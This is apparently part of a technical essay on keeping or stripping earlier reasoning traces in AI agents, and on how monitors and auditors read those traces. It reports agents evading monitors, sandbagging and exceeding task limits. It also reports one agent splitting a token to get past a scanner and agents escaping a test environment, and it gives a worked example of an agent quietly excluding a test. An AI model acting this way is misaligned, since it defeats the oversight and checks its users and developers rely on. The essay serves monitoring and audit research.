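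Chance is another possibility. With all traces kept, the three runs of Qwen3-8B in the deletion study solved 231, 286 and 302 of 794 tasks, or 29 to 38 percent. With earlier traces removed, they solved 258, 269 and 304. Pairing the runs in this order gives differences of −3.4, +2.1 and −0.3 percentage points. An interval calculated from these three differences extends from about −7.4 to +6.4, which includes the whole range that Liu and colleagues found. The published interval is narrower because it was calculated by resampling tasks, which doesn't fully account for the variation between runs.

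The system prompts may have differed too. When Liu and colleagues added instructions for multi-turn work to the benchmark's default prompt, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 22.7 to 37.2 percent. Repeating the default prompt to make it equally long had almost no effect, so the gain came from the instructions themselves. A model with clearer instructions may need its old plans less, though neither paper tested this.

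The two results are therefore compatible with a small benefit for Qwen3-8B, and neither suggests a large loss like Baichuan's.

### MiniMax's figures for M2

Developers have published few comparisons of their own. MiniMax released the following scores for M2 in November 2025.

| Benchmark | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² | 87 | 64 | +23 |
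| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | +12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | +7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | +6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | +2.2 |

In Tau², the model handles service requests in conversation with a simulated customer, and BrowseComp consists of difficult web searches. MiniMax doesn't report the number of runs or margins of error. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a difference of 2.2 points is 11 tasks, which could easily be chance in a single run. The differences on Tau² and BrowseComp are much harder to explain by chance. Still, MiniMax is reporting on its own product, in a post urging customers to send the reasoning back.

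The later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), describes the comparison more exactly but gives no new numbers. The comparison tested full stripping, which removes the reasoning traces from all previous steps before each call to the model. The losses therefore include the effect of removing reasoning from the current tool loop, so they can't be compared directly with the deletion sensitivities above.

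*The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports particularly large gains from keeping reasoning traces in deep search and software engineering. The 2025 figures support this for search, but software engineering had the smallest gain of the five benchmarks. The paper's later claim may refer to other benchmarks or to a newer model in the series.

Of the models in the deletion study, M2 is the closest to a documented case of training with traces and testing without them. Its fine-tuning data alternate reasoning with actions and tool results, and MiniMax designed the model to read all its earlier reasoning at each step. But the comparison doesn't include a version of M2 trained on stripped histories. That version might have lost less performance because it would have learned to work without the traces, or it might have lost just as much because the information would still be missing.

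MiniMax doesn't always keep the reasoning either. When it tested the newer M2.7 on BrowseComp, the software dropped all the assistant's replies and tool results once they filled more than 30 percent of the context window.

### The Claude Code fault as a deployment mismatch

The fault in Claude Code described earlier shows that a mismatch can begin after a model's release. Claude Code normally keeps earlier reasoning so that Claude has a record of why it made each edit and tool call. Anthropic says it released the faulty update, which affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, on March 26, 2026 and fixed it on April 10.

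Each request from an affected session kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was in a tool loop, the reasoning from that loop disappeared too. Some user complaints, such as repetition, resemble the symptoms in the deletion study, but Anthropic did not publish success rates with and without the fault.

Anthropic could not reproduce the problem at first. It occurred only in sessions that had gone idle, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed thinking hid it in most command-line sessions. An internal experiment with message queues also made it harder to find. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code instead of a test version.

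A rendering test on a fresh conversation would also have missed this fault, because the template and the model were working correctly and only the requests from certain sessions were wrong. Developers therefore need to check prompts from the real application, including those from sessions that have been open for a long time.

### Comparing the tokens

A *parity test* checks whether the tokens before a target in training are the same as the tokens the deployed model receives at that point. The developer runs a fixed conversation through the production client and saves the prompt tokens that reach the model. The same messages then go through the training pipeline, and the developer takes everything before the corresponding target. This function finds the first place where the two lists differ:

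```python
def first_difference(training, serving):
    for i, (a, b) in enumerate(zip(training, serving)):
        if a != b:
            return i
    if len(training) != len(serving):
        return min(len(training), len(serving))
    return None
```

Decoding a few tokens on either side of the point where the token lists differ usually reveals the cause. Suppose training keeps reasoning traces but the server removes earlier ones when a new user message arrives. In the running example with traces A and B, the lists built after the tool result match. The lists built after message 2 differ at the start of the first assistant message, because the server's prompt is missing trace A. A difference at the very end may be harmless, because some templates put the opening think tag in the prompt while the training data include it in the target.

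The test conversation has to contain the situations in which traces tend to disappear.

| Situation in the test | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Two tool calls after one user message | Full stripping, for example because tool results have the user label |
| A second user message | Stripping at user turns |
| A user message during a tool loop | Loss of the current turn's reasoning |
| A session resumed after a long pause | Clean-up that runs too often |
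| A switch to another model and back | Reasoning that the other model cannot read |
| An old reply without reasoning | Empty think blocks in only one rendering |

Fireworks AI runs a shared regression test on its own training renderers to check that each history mode keeps and removes the right traces, and that each conversation produces the expected number of training examples. The test only confirms that each mode works as documented, so developers who train there still have to choose the mode that matches their deployment.

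The comparison should cover the whole prompt, including the system prompt and tool declarations. Liu and colleagues presented the same history either as separate messages in the model's own format or as one long user message. Scores were about 6 to 8 points higher with separate messages, a larger gain than the researchers got from keeping old reasoning. A pipeline could therefore pass a test for missing reasoning and still have a more harmful difference elsewhere in the prompt.

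### Testing what the model can recall

When the prompt tokens are not available, as with closed models, the hidden-number test can show whether the model can still see its earlier reasoning. The developer runs the same test through the training system and the deployed application. If the model recalls its number in training but not in deployment, the application has probably lost reasoning traces that training kept. The opposite result suggests that the model was trained on histories without them.

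A four-digit number is better than one between 1 and 100 because a lucky match is less likely. The developer should leave out any run in which the model states the number in a visible reply. To test a tool loop, the developer can ask the model to choose the number before its first tool call and pass it to the second. A model will fail this version under full stripping but can still pass under stripping at user turns.

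If the reasoning is encrypted, the developer can't see which number the model chose, but can ask for it in several branches of the conversation, as in the Hangman experiment. If the branches agree, the developer should repeat the test with the reasoning blocks removed, where the provider allows it, to check whether they agreed only because the model tends to pick that number.

A pass shows only that the model can read an old trace when asked about it. To learn whether the trace helps with real work, the developer needs success rates.

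### Counting repeated calls

Repeated tool calls, meaning calls with the same function name and arguments, are easy to count from ordinary logs. The count needs a baseline, because models repeat calls even with their full history. In the deletion study, 15 to 44 percent of sessions with all traces kept contained a repeated call. Some repeats are sensible, such as listing a directory again after moving a file.

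Counting repeated calls is more useful than recording only whether a session has any, which treats a session with two identical calls the same as one with 418. The developer should also record how many calls each task takes and how often the agent stops without finishing. When GLM-Z1-9B lost its old traces, the share of sessions with a repeated call fell from 15.0 to 7.8 percent. This measure alone would have made the deletion look like an improvement, even though the model was solving far fewer tasks.

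### Measuring the loss on real tasks

For a direct measurement, Li and colleagues propose a screen with two conditions. The model attempts 200 tasks with its old traces and 200 without them, and the difference in success is its deletion sensitivity. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ the numbers of tasks, the standard error in percentage points is

$$SE = 100\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

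With 200 tasks per condition and success rates around 40 percent, the 95 percent margin is $1.96 \times SE$, or about 9.6 points. The screen would easily detect a loss as large as Baichuan's, but not the losses of 3 to 5 points reported for the small Qwen3 models. A margin of 3 points would take about 2,000 tasks per condition.

Small tests can be misleading. In an early test of GLM-Z1-32B with 40 tasks and three seeds, the success rate was 53.3 percent with traces and 43.3 percent without them. In the full study, this gap shrank from 10 points to 1.3.

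Li and colleagues recommend keeping the traces only if the whole interval lies above 10 points, and otherwise deleting them and monitoring the logs. Under this rule, a model whose true loss is 15 points has only about a 17 percent chance of keeping its traces. That might suit a service where keeping traces is difficult or expensive. A developer who can keep them cheaply should delete them only once the test has ruled out a loss that matters.

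The margin can often be smaller if the model attempts the same tasks in both conditions. Let $b$ be the number of tasks it solves only with its traces, $c$ the number it solves only without them, and $n$ the total. Then

$$\Delta = 100\,\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad SE = \frac{100}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 30, $c$ is 10 and $n$ is 200, the loss is 10 points, with a margin of about 6 points. The formula for separate groups of tasks would give a margin of nearly 10 points. Neither formula accounts for all the variation between runs, which reached 9 points for Qwen3-8B with its traces kept, so the developer should use several seeds.

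The screen measures how much worse a model does when old traces are deleted, but not why. To find out whether training is responsible, a developer can run it on both models from the previous section's comparison, one trained with old traces and one without. If only the model trained with traces does worse without them, it has learned to depend on them. If both decline equally, the traces probably contain information needed for the task, and retraining on stripped histories is unlikely to help.

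The result applies only to the model version and type of task tested. Li and colleagues advise repeating the screen after any retraining, and for tasks unlike the function calls in BFCL. After a change to the template, client or gateway, the first step is to rerun the parity test, which takes much less work than running several hundred tasks.

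## Monitoring reasoning when earlier traces are kept, removed or hidden

A *monitor* is a person or model that reads an agent's reasoning traces and actions to detect unwanted behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Keeping or removing earlier traces can affect monitorability because it changes what the model needs to write down. The monitor may also be able to read more or less of the conversation than the model can.

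### The log, the prompt and the monitor's view

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a test suite finish within ten minutes without skipping any tests. The agent takes two steps, the user tells it to go ahead, and the agent takes a third step in the new user turn. All its earlier reasoning traces stay in the prompt.

| Step | Reasoning trace | Visible output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | `test_upload` alone takes twelve minutes. A narrower file pattern would leave it out, and the suite would finish in time. | Opens the settings file |
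| 1.2 | The pattern is on line 12. I'll report the timings first. | Lists the slowest tests and offers to adjust the settings |
| 2.1 | Now line 12. | Changes the pattern from `test_*` to `test_[a-t]*` |

The edit breaks the user's rule because the new pattern no longer matches `test_upload`. The reason for the edit appears only in the trace from step 1.1. The next table shows where that trace is available at step 2.1 in different systems.

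| System | Saved log | Model's prompt | Monitor's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation, monitor reads the whole log | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preservation, monitor reads only the latest user turn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Preservation with encrypted traces, outside auditor | Encrypted copy | Yes | A summary at most |
| Stripping at user turns, monitor reads the whole log | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stripping at user turns, monitor reads the model's prompt | Yes | No | No |
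| Client deletes the trace before saving | No | No | No |

A monitor that reads the log can therefore have access to more of the agent's earlier reasoning than the agent does. An outside auditor sees less when the traces are encrypted, because even a summary may leave out the sentence about the file pattern.

### Arguments for stripping

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why traces may be worth monitoring. First, a model may have to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, because a transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces a token, so longer chains of reasoning have to pass through the text. Second, a model may tend to write out its reasoning even on easier tasks that don't require it. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable, since training or awareness of the monitor could weaken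 it.

They describe the trace as the model's working memory. Removing earlier traces limits this memory to one step or one user turn. In the example, the agent would reach step 2.1 without its earlier reasoning. It would have to either work out again what to change or find the plan in a file or an earlier reply. Either way, the monitor would have another chance to detect the plan.

Suppose a monitor reads each user turn separately and detects an agent's plan in 60 percent of the traces that state it. If the agent has to state the plan in each of five turns and the monitor's misses are independent, the chance of detecting it at least once rises from 60 percent to $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because a monitor that misses a plan once will often miss it again.

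If a trace contained a message that only the model could decode, stripping the trace would also keep that message from reaching later turns. This benefit is hypothetical for now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reports no evidence of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

The argument for stripping earlier reasoning depends on the model having to write its plan again. A simple plan like the one in the example may not need any written reasoning, and the number of plans like this is probably growing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can reason better without a trace when their base model predicts text more accurately, and that some architecture changes have the same effect.

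A plan may also become less candid when a model moves it into visible text. Developers train visible replies to look helpful and harmless, which discourages statements that a trace can contain, such as an intention to cheat. An agent that has to leave itself a note in a file might write "narrow pattern on line 12" without stating the purpose.

### Arguments for preservation

When earlier reasoning stays in the agent's context, the traces form a connected record. A monitor that reads "Now line 12" can go back to step 1.1 to find out what the agent meant, since the agent could read that trace too. When earlier reasoning is removed from the context, the log may contain several separate attempts at a plan, and it can be hard to tell whether the agent continued an earlier one or made a new one.

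The disadvantage of keeping earlier traces is that the agent doesn't need to repeat a plan that is still in its prompt. A monitor that reads only the latest user turn can miss the plan and see just a few words of reasoning and an ordinary edit. Reinforcement learning could make such short traces more common if later rewards teach the model to use its earlier traces as notes.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) offers a way to make the comparison more precise. The paper writes $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the trace and $O$ for the output. The trace can help a monitor predict a property of the output only if $I(Z;O \mid X)$ is above zero, meaning that the trace carries information about the output beyond what is in the prompt. The paper defines the *uplift* from reading the trace as

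$$\delta = \alpha_{\text{CoT}} - \alpha_{\text{Prompt}}$$

where the two terms are the monitor's accuracy with the trace and with the prompt alone.

The same reasoning extends to old traces. Let $V$ be the visible history at the start of a new user turn, $Z_{\text{old}}$ the traces from earlier turns, and $Z$ and $O$ what the model writes next. Under stripping at user turns, the model reads only $V$, so

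$$I(Z_{\text{old}}; Z, O \mid V) = 0$$

An ideal monitor that has the visible history would therefore gain nothing from the old traces when predicting the model's next output. If the old traces are kept, the model also reads $Z_{\text{old}}$, and the quantity can be positive. When it is, a monitor without those traces lacks information that may determine what the model does.

Even when the old traces are stripped from the agent's context, they are worth giving to a real monitor. From the trace at step 1.1, the monitor would learn that the new pattern excludes a test, which it might otherwise overlook. The trace also shows what the agent intended in the first turn, which may matter to an auditor whatever the agent does later.

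### What experiments have tested

The evidence is mixed on whether a model writes shorter reasoning traces when it can read its old ones. Qwen3-8B wrote shorter traces in the file-lock experiment of *Computation, Not Memory*, but Chen and colleagues' model did so in only two of four kinds of conversation. Both studies measured length, and a shorter trace may still contain the part that a monitor needs.

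In the swap experiment, agents acted on reasoning written for a different history, which suggests that the current trace is relevant to monitoring. But *Computation, Not Memory* did not test a monitor. None of the monitoring studies discussed below measures how keeping or removing the agent's old traces affects the monitor's accuracy, so both arguments remain largely untested.

An experiment could give agents multi-turn tasks with a tempting forbidden shortcut, preserving earlier reasoning in half the runs and stripping it at user turns in the other half. One monitor would read only the latest user turn and another the whole log. If preservation lets agents leave plans unstated, the difference between the two monitors' detection rates should be larger when reasoning is preserved. The researchers would need to calculate these rates only over runs where the agent took the shortcut, because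 preservation may also change how often it does so. They would also need honest runs to measure false alarms.

### Asking a model for its reasons afterwards

An auditor who notices the changed file pattern could ask the agent why it made the change. If the system has removed the trace, the agent has to answer from the visible history.

Suppose in another session the agent made the same tool calls and gave the same replies, but it reasoned in its hidden trace that the new pattern would exclude some leftover temporary files. Once the traces are removed, the two prompts are identical, as in the Hangman example, so the agent's answer can't help the auditor tell the sessions apart.

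If an auditor asks an agent about earlier reasoning that is no longer in its prompt, the agent's answer is a reconstruction. It may still be correct, since the same model may well arrive at the same reasoning twice. If the trace is still in the prompt, the agent can report what it wrote, but the auditor should compare that report with the log because it is also new text.

*Computation, Not Memory* provides some related evidence, although its questions to the model were about facts rather than reasons. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B identified almost perfectly whether a file was locked if its lock status had not changed since the history last stated it (AUROC 0.99). But when the model acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files of this kind, which the history listed as locked. Correct answers about the lock were therefore a poor guide to the model's actions.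 After an odd number of toggles, its answers favoured the outdated state, and the AUROC fell to 0.28.

The researchers also copied activations between two histories that differed in one lock. In the middle layers, the answer to the question depended mostly on activations at the question's own tokens, while the action depended more on the rest of the history. Copying activations from the rest of the history at one layer recovered up to 57 percent of the difference for Qwen3-8B. A model's answer about its situation can therefore depend on different parts of the prompt than its action does.

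### How well monitors read traces

In one early experiment, OpenAI gave a monitor the traces, actions and final outputs of coding agents that had to make unit tests pass. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. Because it also read the actions and outputs, the experiment did not measure how much the traces helped.

Later studies separate the monitor's inputs. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses monitors that read only the trace, only the actions, or all messages. It covers models that run the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation before each token. The researchers add something to the task that can help the model pass, such as a hint, and check whether the monitor attributes the success to it:

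$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hint}, \text{pass})}{R},\, 1\right)$$

Here $R$ is the smallest share of successes that must be due to the hint. If the model passes 40 percent of the time without the hint and 80 percent with it, at least half of its successes with the hint must be due to the hint, so $R$ is 0.5. A monitor that flags 40 percent of all successes with the hint scores 0.8.

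A monitor that flags every run would score 1, because the formula does not count false alarms. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses a stricter measure for some of its tests, the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of real cases flagged) and specificity (the share of other cases not flagged). A monitor that flags everything scores 0 on this measure, while one with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 scores about 0.85.

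*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead has a language model rate the traces for *legibility*, whether a reader can follow them, and *coverage*, whether they contain the reasoning behind the output. When a model keeps its old traces, the coverage of a new trace can depend on the earlier ones. "Now line 12" has almost no coverage alone but much more when the rater can also read step 1.1. If a developer switches to preservation and still rates each trace separately, the coverage score may fall even though the traces together contain the reasoning.

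In the newest results, OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its traces. The Stack quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", so the drop also affects monitors that read more than the trace.

*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's distinction between ordinary tests and *adversarial* ones, which give the model an incentive to evade the monitor. OpenAI says the evidence that Astra can evade its monitors comes largely from adversarial tests. In these, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out assigned sabotage unnoticed. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained tool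 calls but no reasoning. Retention policy makes no difference to monitoring these attacks, because they contain no reasoning to keep or remove.

OpenAI also measures *controllability*, the share of cases in which a model follows an instruction about how to write its trace, such as avoiding a certain word. A low score is better for monitoring, because a model that can't control its trace is less able to hide something in it. The figures for the first two models come from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, and the others come from Financial Express.

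| Model | Controllability | Length of trace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The first two rows aren't directly comparable with the others, since longer traces are harder for models to control. GPT-5.5 and Astra were measured over the same range of trace lengths, and the rise between them is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show exactly how much monitoring has worsened. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared controllability with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between the two depended on the type of instruction and the monitoring test.

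The evidence on reinforcement learning is also mixed. The study that The Decoder describes found that training on problems with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's later work on the model lifecycle found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase it. The effect may depend on what the training rewards, so developers can't assume that more reinforcement learning will keep traces hard to control. OpenAI calls controllability and reasoning without a trace "imperfect proxies" but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

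A reasoning trace can be informative even if it doesn't prevent harm. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cyberattacks, the model often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them, according to Financial Express. A monitor that could read those traces would have had useful evidence.

### How rewards change what traces reveal

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning models grades the final result, not the trace. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is why traces can reveal intentions that a model would not put in a reply. If a grader penalises a trace for mentioning a shortcut, the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

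Grading only the outputs doesn't remove all the pressure on traces. The same weights produce the trace and the reply, so training replies to look good may also change the traces. If people see traces when they rate replies, their preferences about them can also affect training through the reward model. Developers can also create pressure by using a monitor to find and close loopholes in training tasks. Over repeated training runs, this could leave the loopholes that models exploit without mentioning them in their traces. These effects are possible, but Korbak and colleagues don't estimate their size.

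Developers have also exposed traces to graders by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that made about 8 percent of traces available to the reward function for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Because of this exposure, we can't rule out that the reward function penalised honest reasoning, though exposure alone doesn't show that it did.

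OpenAI made a similar mistake, accidentally grading chains of thought during RL, and concluded from its own investigation that substantial effects on monitorability were unlikely. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the additional concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

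Preserving earlier traces makes it easier to show them to a grader by accident. A grader usually needs the conversation so far to judge a reply. If the pipeline hides the trace behind that reply but gives the grader the model's rendered prompt, the grader receives every earlier trace. If traces were stripped at each user turn, the same prompt would contain none from earlier turns. Developers can check for this leak by searching the grader's input for the nonsense words from the rendering test.

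In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for safety documentation during reinforcement learning. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

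*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds that developers must find out which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If an agent's earlier reasoning is removed between turns, this should include tasks that span several turns, because the model might work out the same plan each turn without writing it down.

### Monitoring the whole trajectory

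OpenAI had practical reasons to give its monitors more history. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. When a scanner blocked an authentication token, the agent split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them at runtime. A monitor that checked each step separately could have found them all acceptable. The agent wrote explicitly, in both its traces and its comments to the user, that the purpose was to get around the scanner.

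OpenAI paused internal use of the agent and added a monitor that follows the entire trajectory and can interrupt a session. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The company did not publish detection rates.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the four layers of OpenAI's current monitoring system. Classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's activations. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. This reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's entire history. For sensitive workloads, a final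 automated check compares the transcript with network logs.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the reviewer checks the most advanced training runs and internal coding agents at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up context. The summary may replace traces that still explain what the agent is doing, so it makes sense to review those traces first.

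OpenAI tested the system on a recording of the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached the servers. Diario TI notes that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. During the actual incident, OpenAI had not turned on these monitors for the evaluations involved.

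Full monitoring is expensive, though perhaps less so than it seems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports an estimate that monitoring adds 20 percent to the inference compute that OpenAI monitors. Prefix caching can reduce the cost. In the 20-turn chat from the earlier sections, with 1,000 tokens per turn, a monitor that rereads the whole log after every turn processes 210,000 tokens. The log only grows at the end, even when old traces are removed from the agent's own prompt, so the monitor's server can read 190,000 of those tokens from its cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the input costs the same as 39,000 new tokens, about twice as much as reading each turn once.

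### An audit procedure

An auditor can only check what the system saved, so the developer has to set up the records before anything goes wrong.

| Record | What it allows an auditor to establish |
|---|---|
| Every raw trace, action and tool result, including empty traces | What the agent wrote and did |
| Exact prompt tokens for every request | What the agent could read |
| Model version, template revision and retention setting | Why a trace was present or missing |
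| Every deletion, summary and model switch | Where the prompt began to differ from the log |
| The monitor's input and verdict | Whether the monitor missed a trace or never received it |

The raw log should be separate from the message list that the client edits, because a clean-up routine could otherwise delete the only copy. OpenAI's guidelines recommend write-once storage, which prevents agents and staff from changing a transcript later. The developer does not always need to store a full copy of every prompt. They can store the token log once and, for each request, record which spans the prompt left out and any text that the template added. An auditor can then reconstruct the prompt and use a stored hash of the original to confirm that the two match exactly.

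The monitor's input should include everything in the agent's prompt and any traces the system has already removed, each labeled with when it was removed. Without those labels, the monitor might attribute an action to a plan that was no longer in the agent's prompt. If the log is too long for the monitor's context window, the monitor can read it in overlapping parts. It can carry forward quotations of possible plans, with their step numbers, because a general summary could omit an important sentence.

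An auditor can test whether a monitor catches violations planned in earlier turns by collecting recorded sessions with known violations, including some in which the plan appears only in the first user turn, and an equal number of honest sessions. The monitor reads each session three times, with only the latest turn, with the agent's exact prompt and with the full log. If it catches many more violations with the full log than with the view it normally gets, that view is too narrow. With 100 violations and a detection rate near 50 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so measuring small differences requires more cases.

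An auditor should replay the decision from the original prompt by sending the stored tokens directly to the same model version with the same sampling settings. Using the current client could remove different traces and change the result. Even with an identical prompt, the model may take a different action because its outputs are sampled, and OpenAI gives the same warning about its own replays. If an action has a 10 percent chance of occurring, it takes 29 replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. The auditor should simulate tool calls so that a replay can't repeat any damage.

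The auditor can test whether an old trace influenced the decision by replaying the prompt with and without that trace. If the agent narrows the file pattern in 24 of 30 replays with the trace from step 1.1 and in 6 of 30 without it, the trace very probably contributed. This comparison is better evidence than the agent's explanation. If the action is equally common without the trace, the agent can choose it from the visible history, and removing the trace would not have prevented it.

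For a closed model, an outside auditor can store the encrypted traces and replay a request where the provider's rules allow it. The auditor should report which conclusions are based only on actions and summaries.

Some outside auditors are getting more access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four organisations in November 2026. One of these organisations, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards. Apollo's team of six will have access to selected models, training checkpoints and monitoring systems for four months. Apollo plans to publish its findings, although OpenAI can ask it to withhold confidential evidence.
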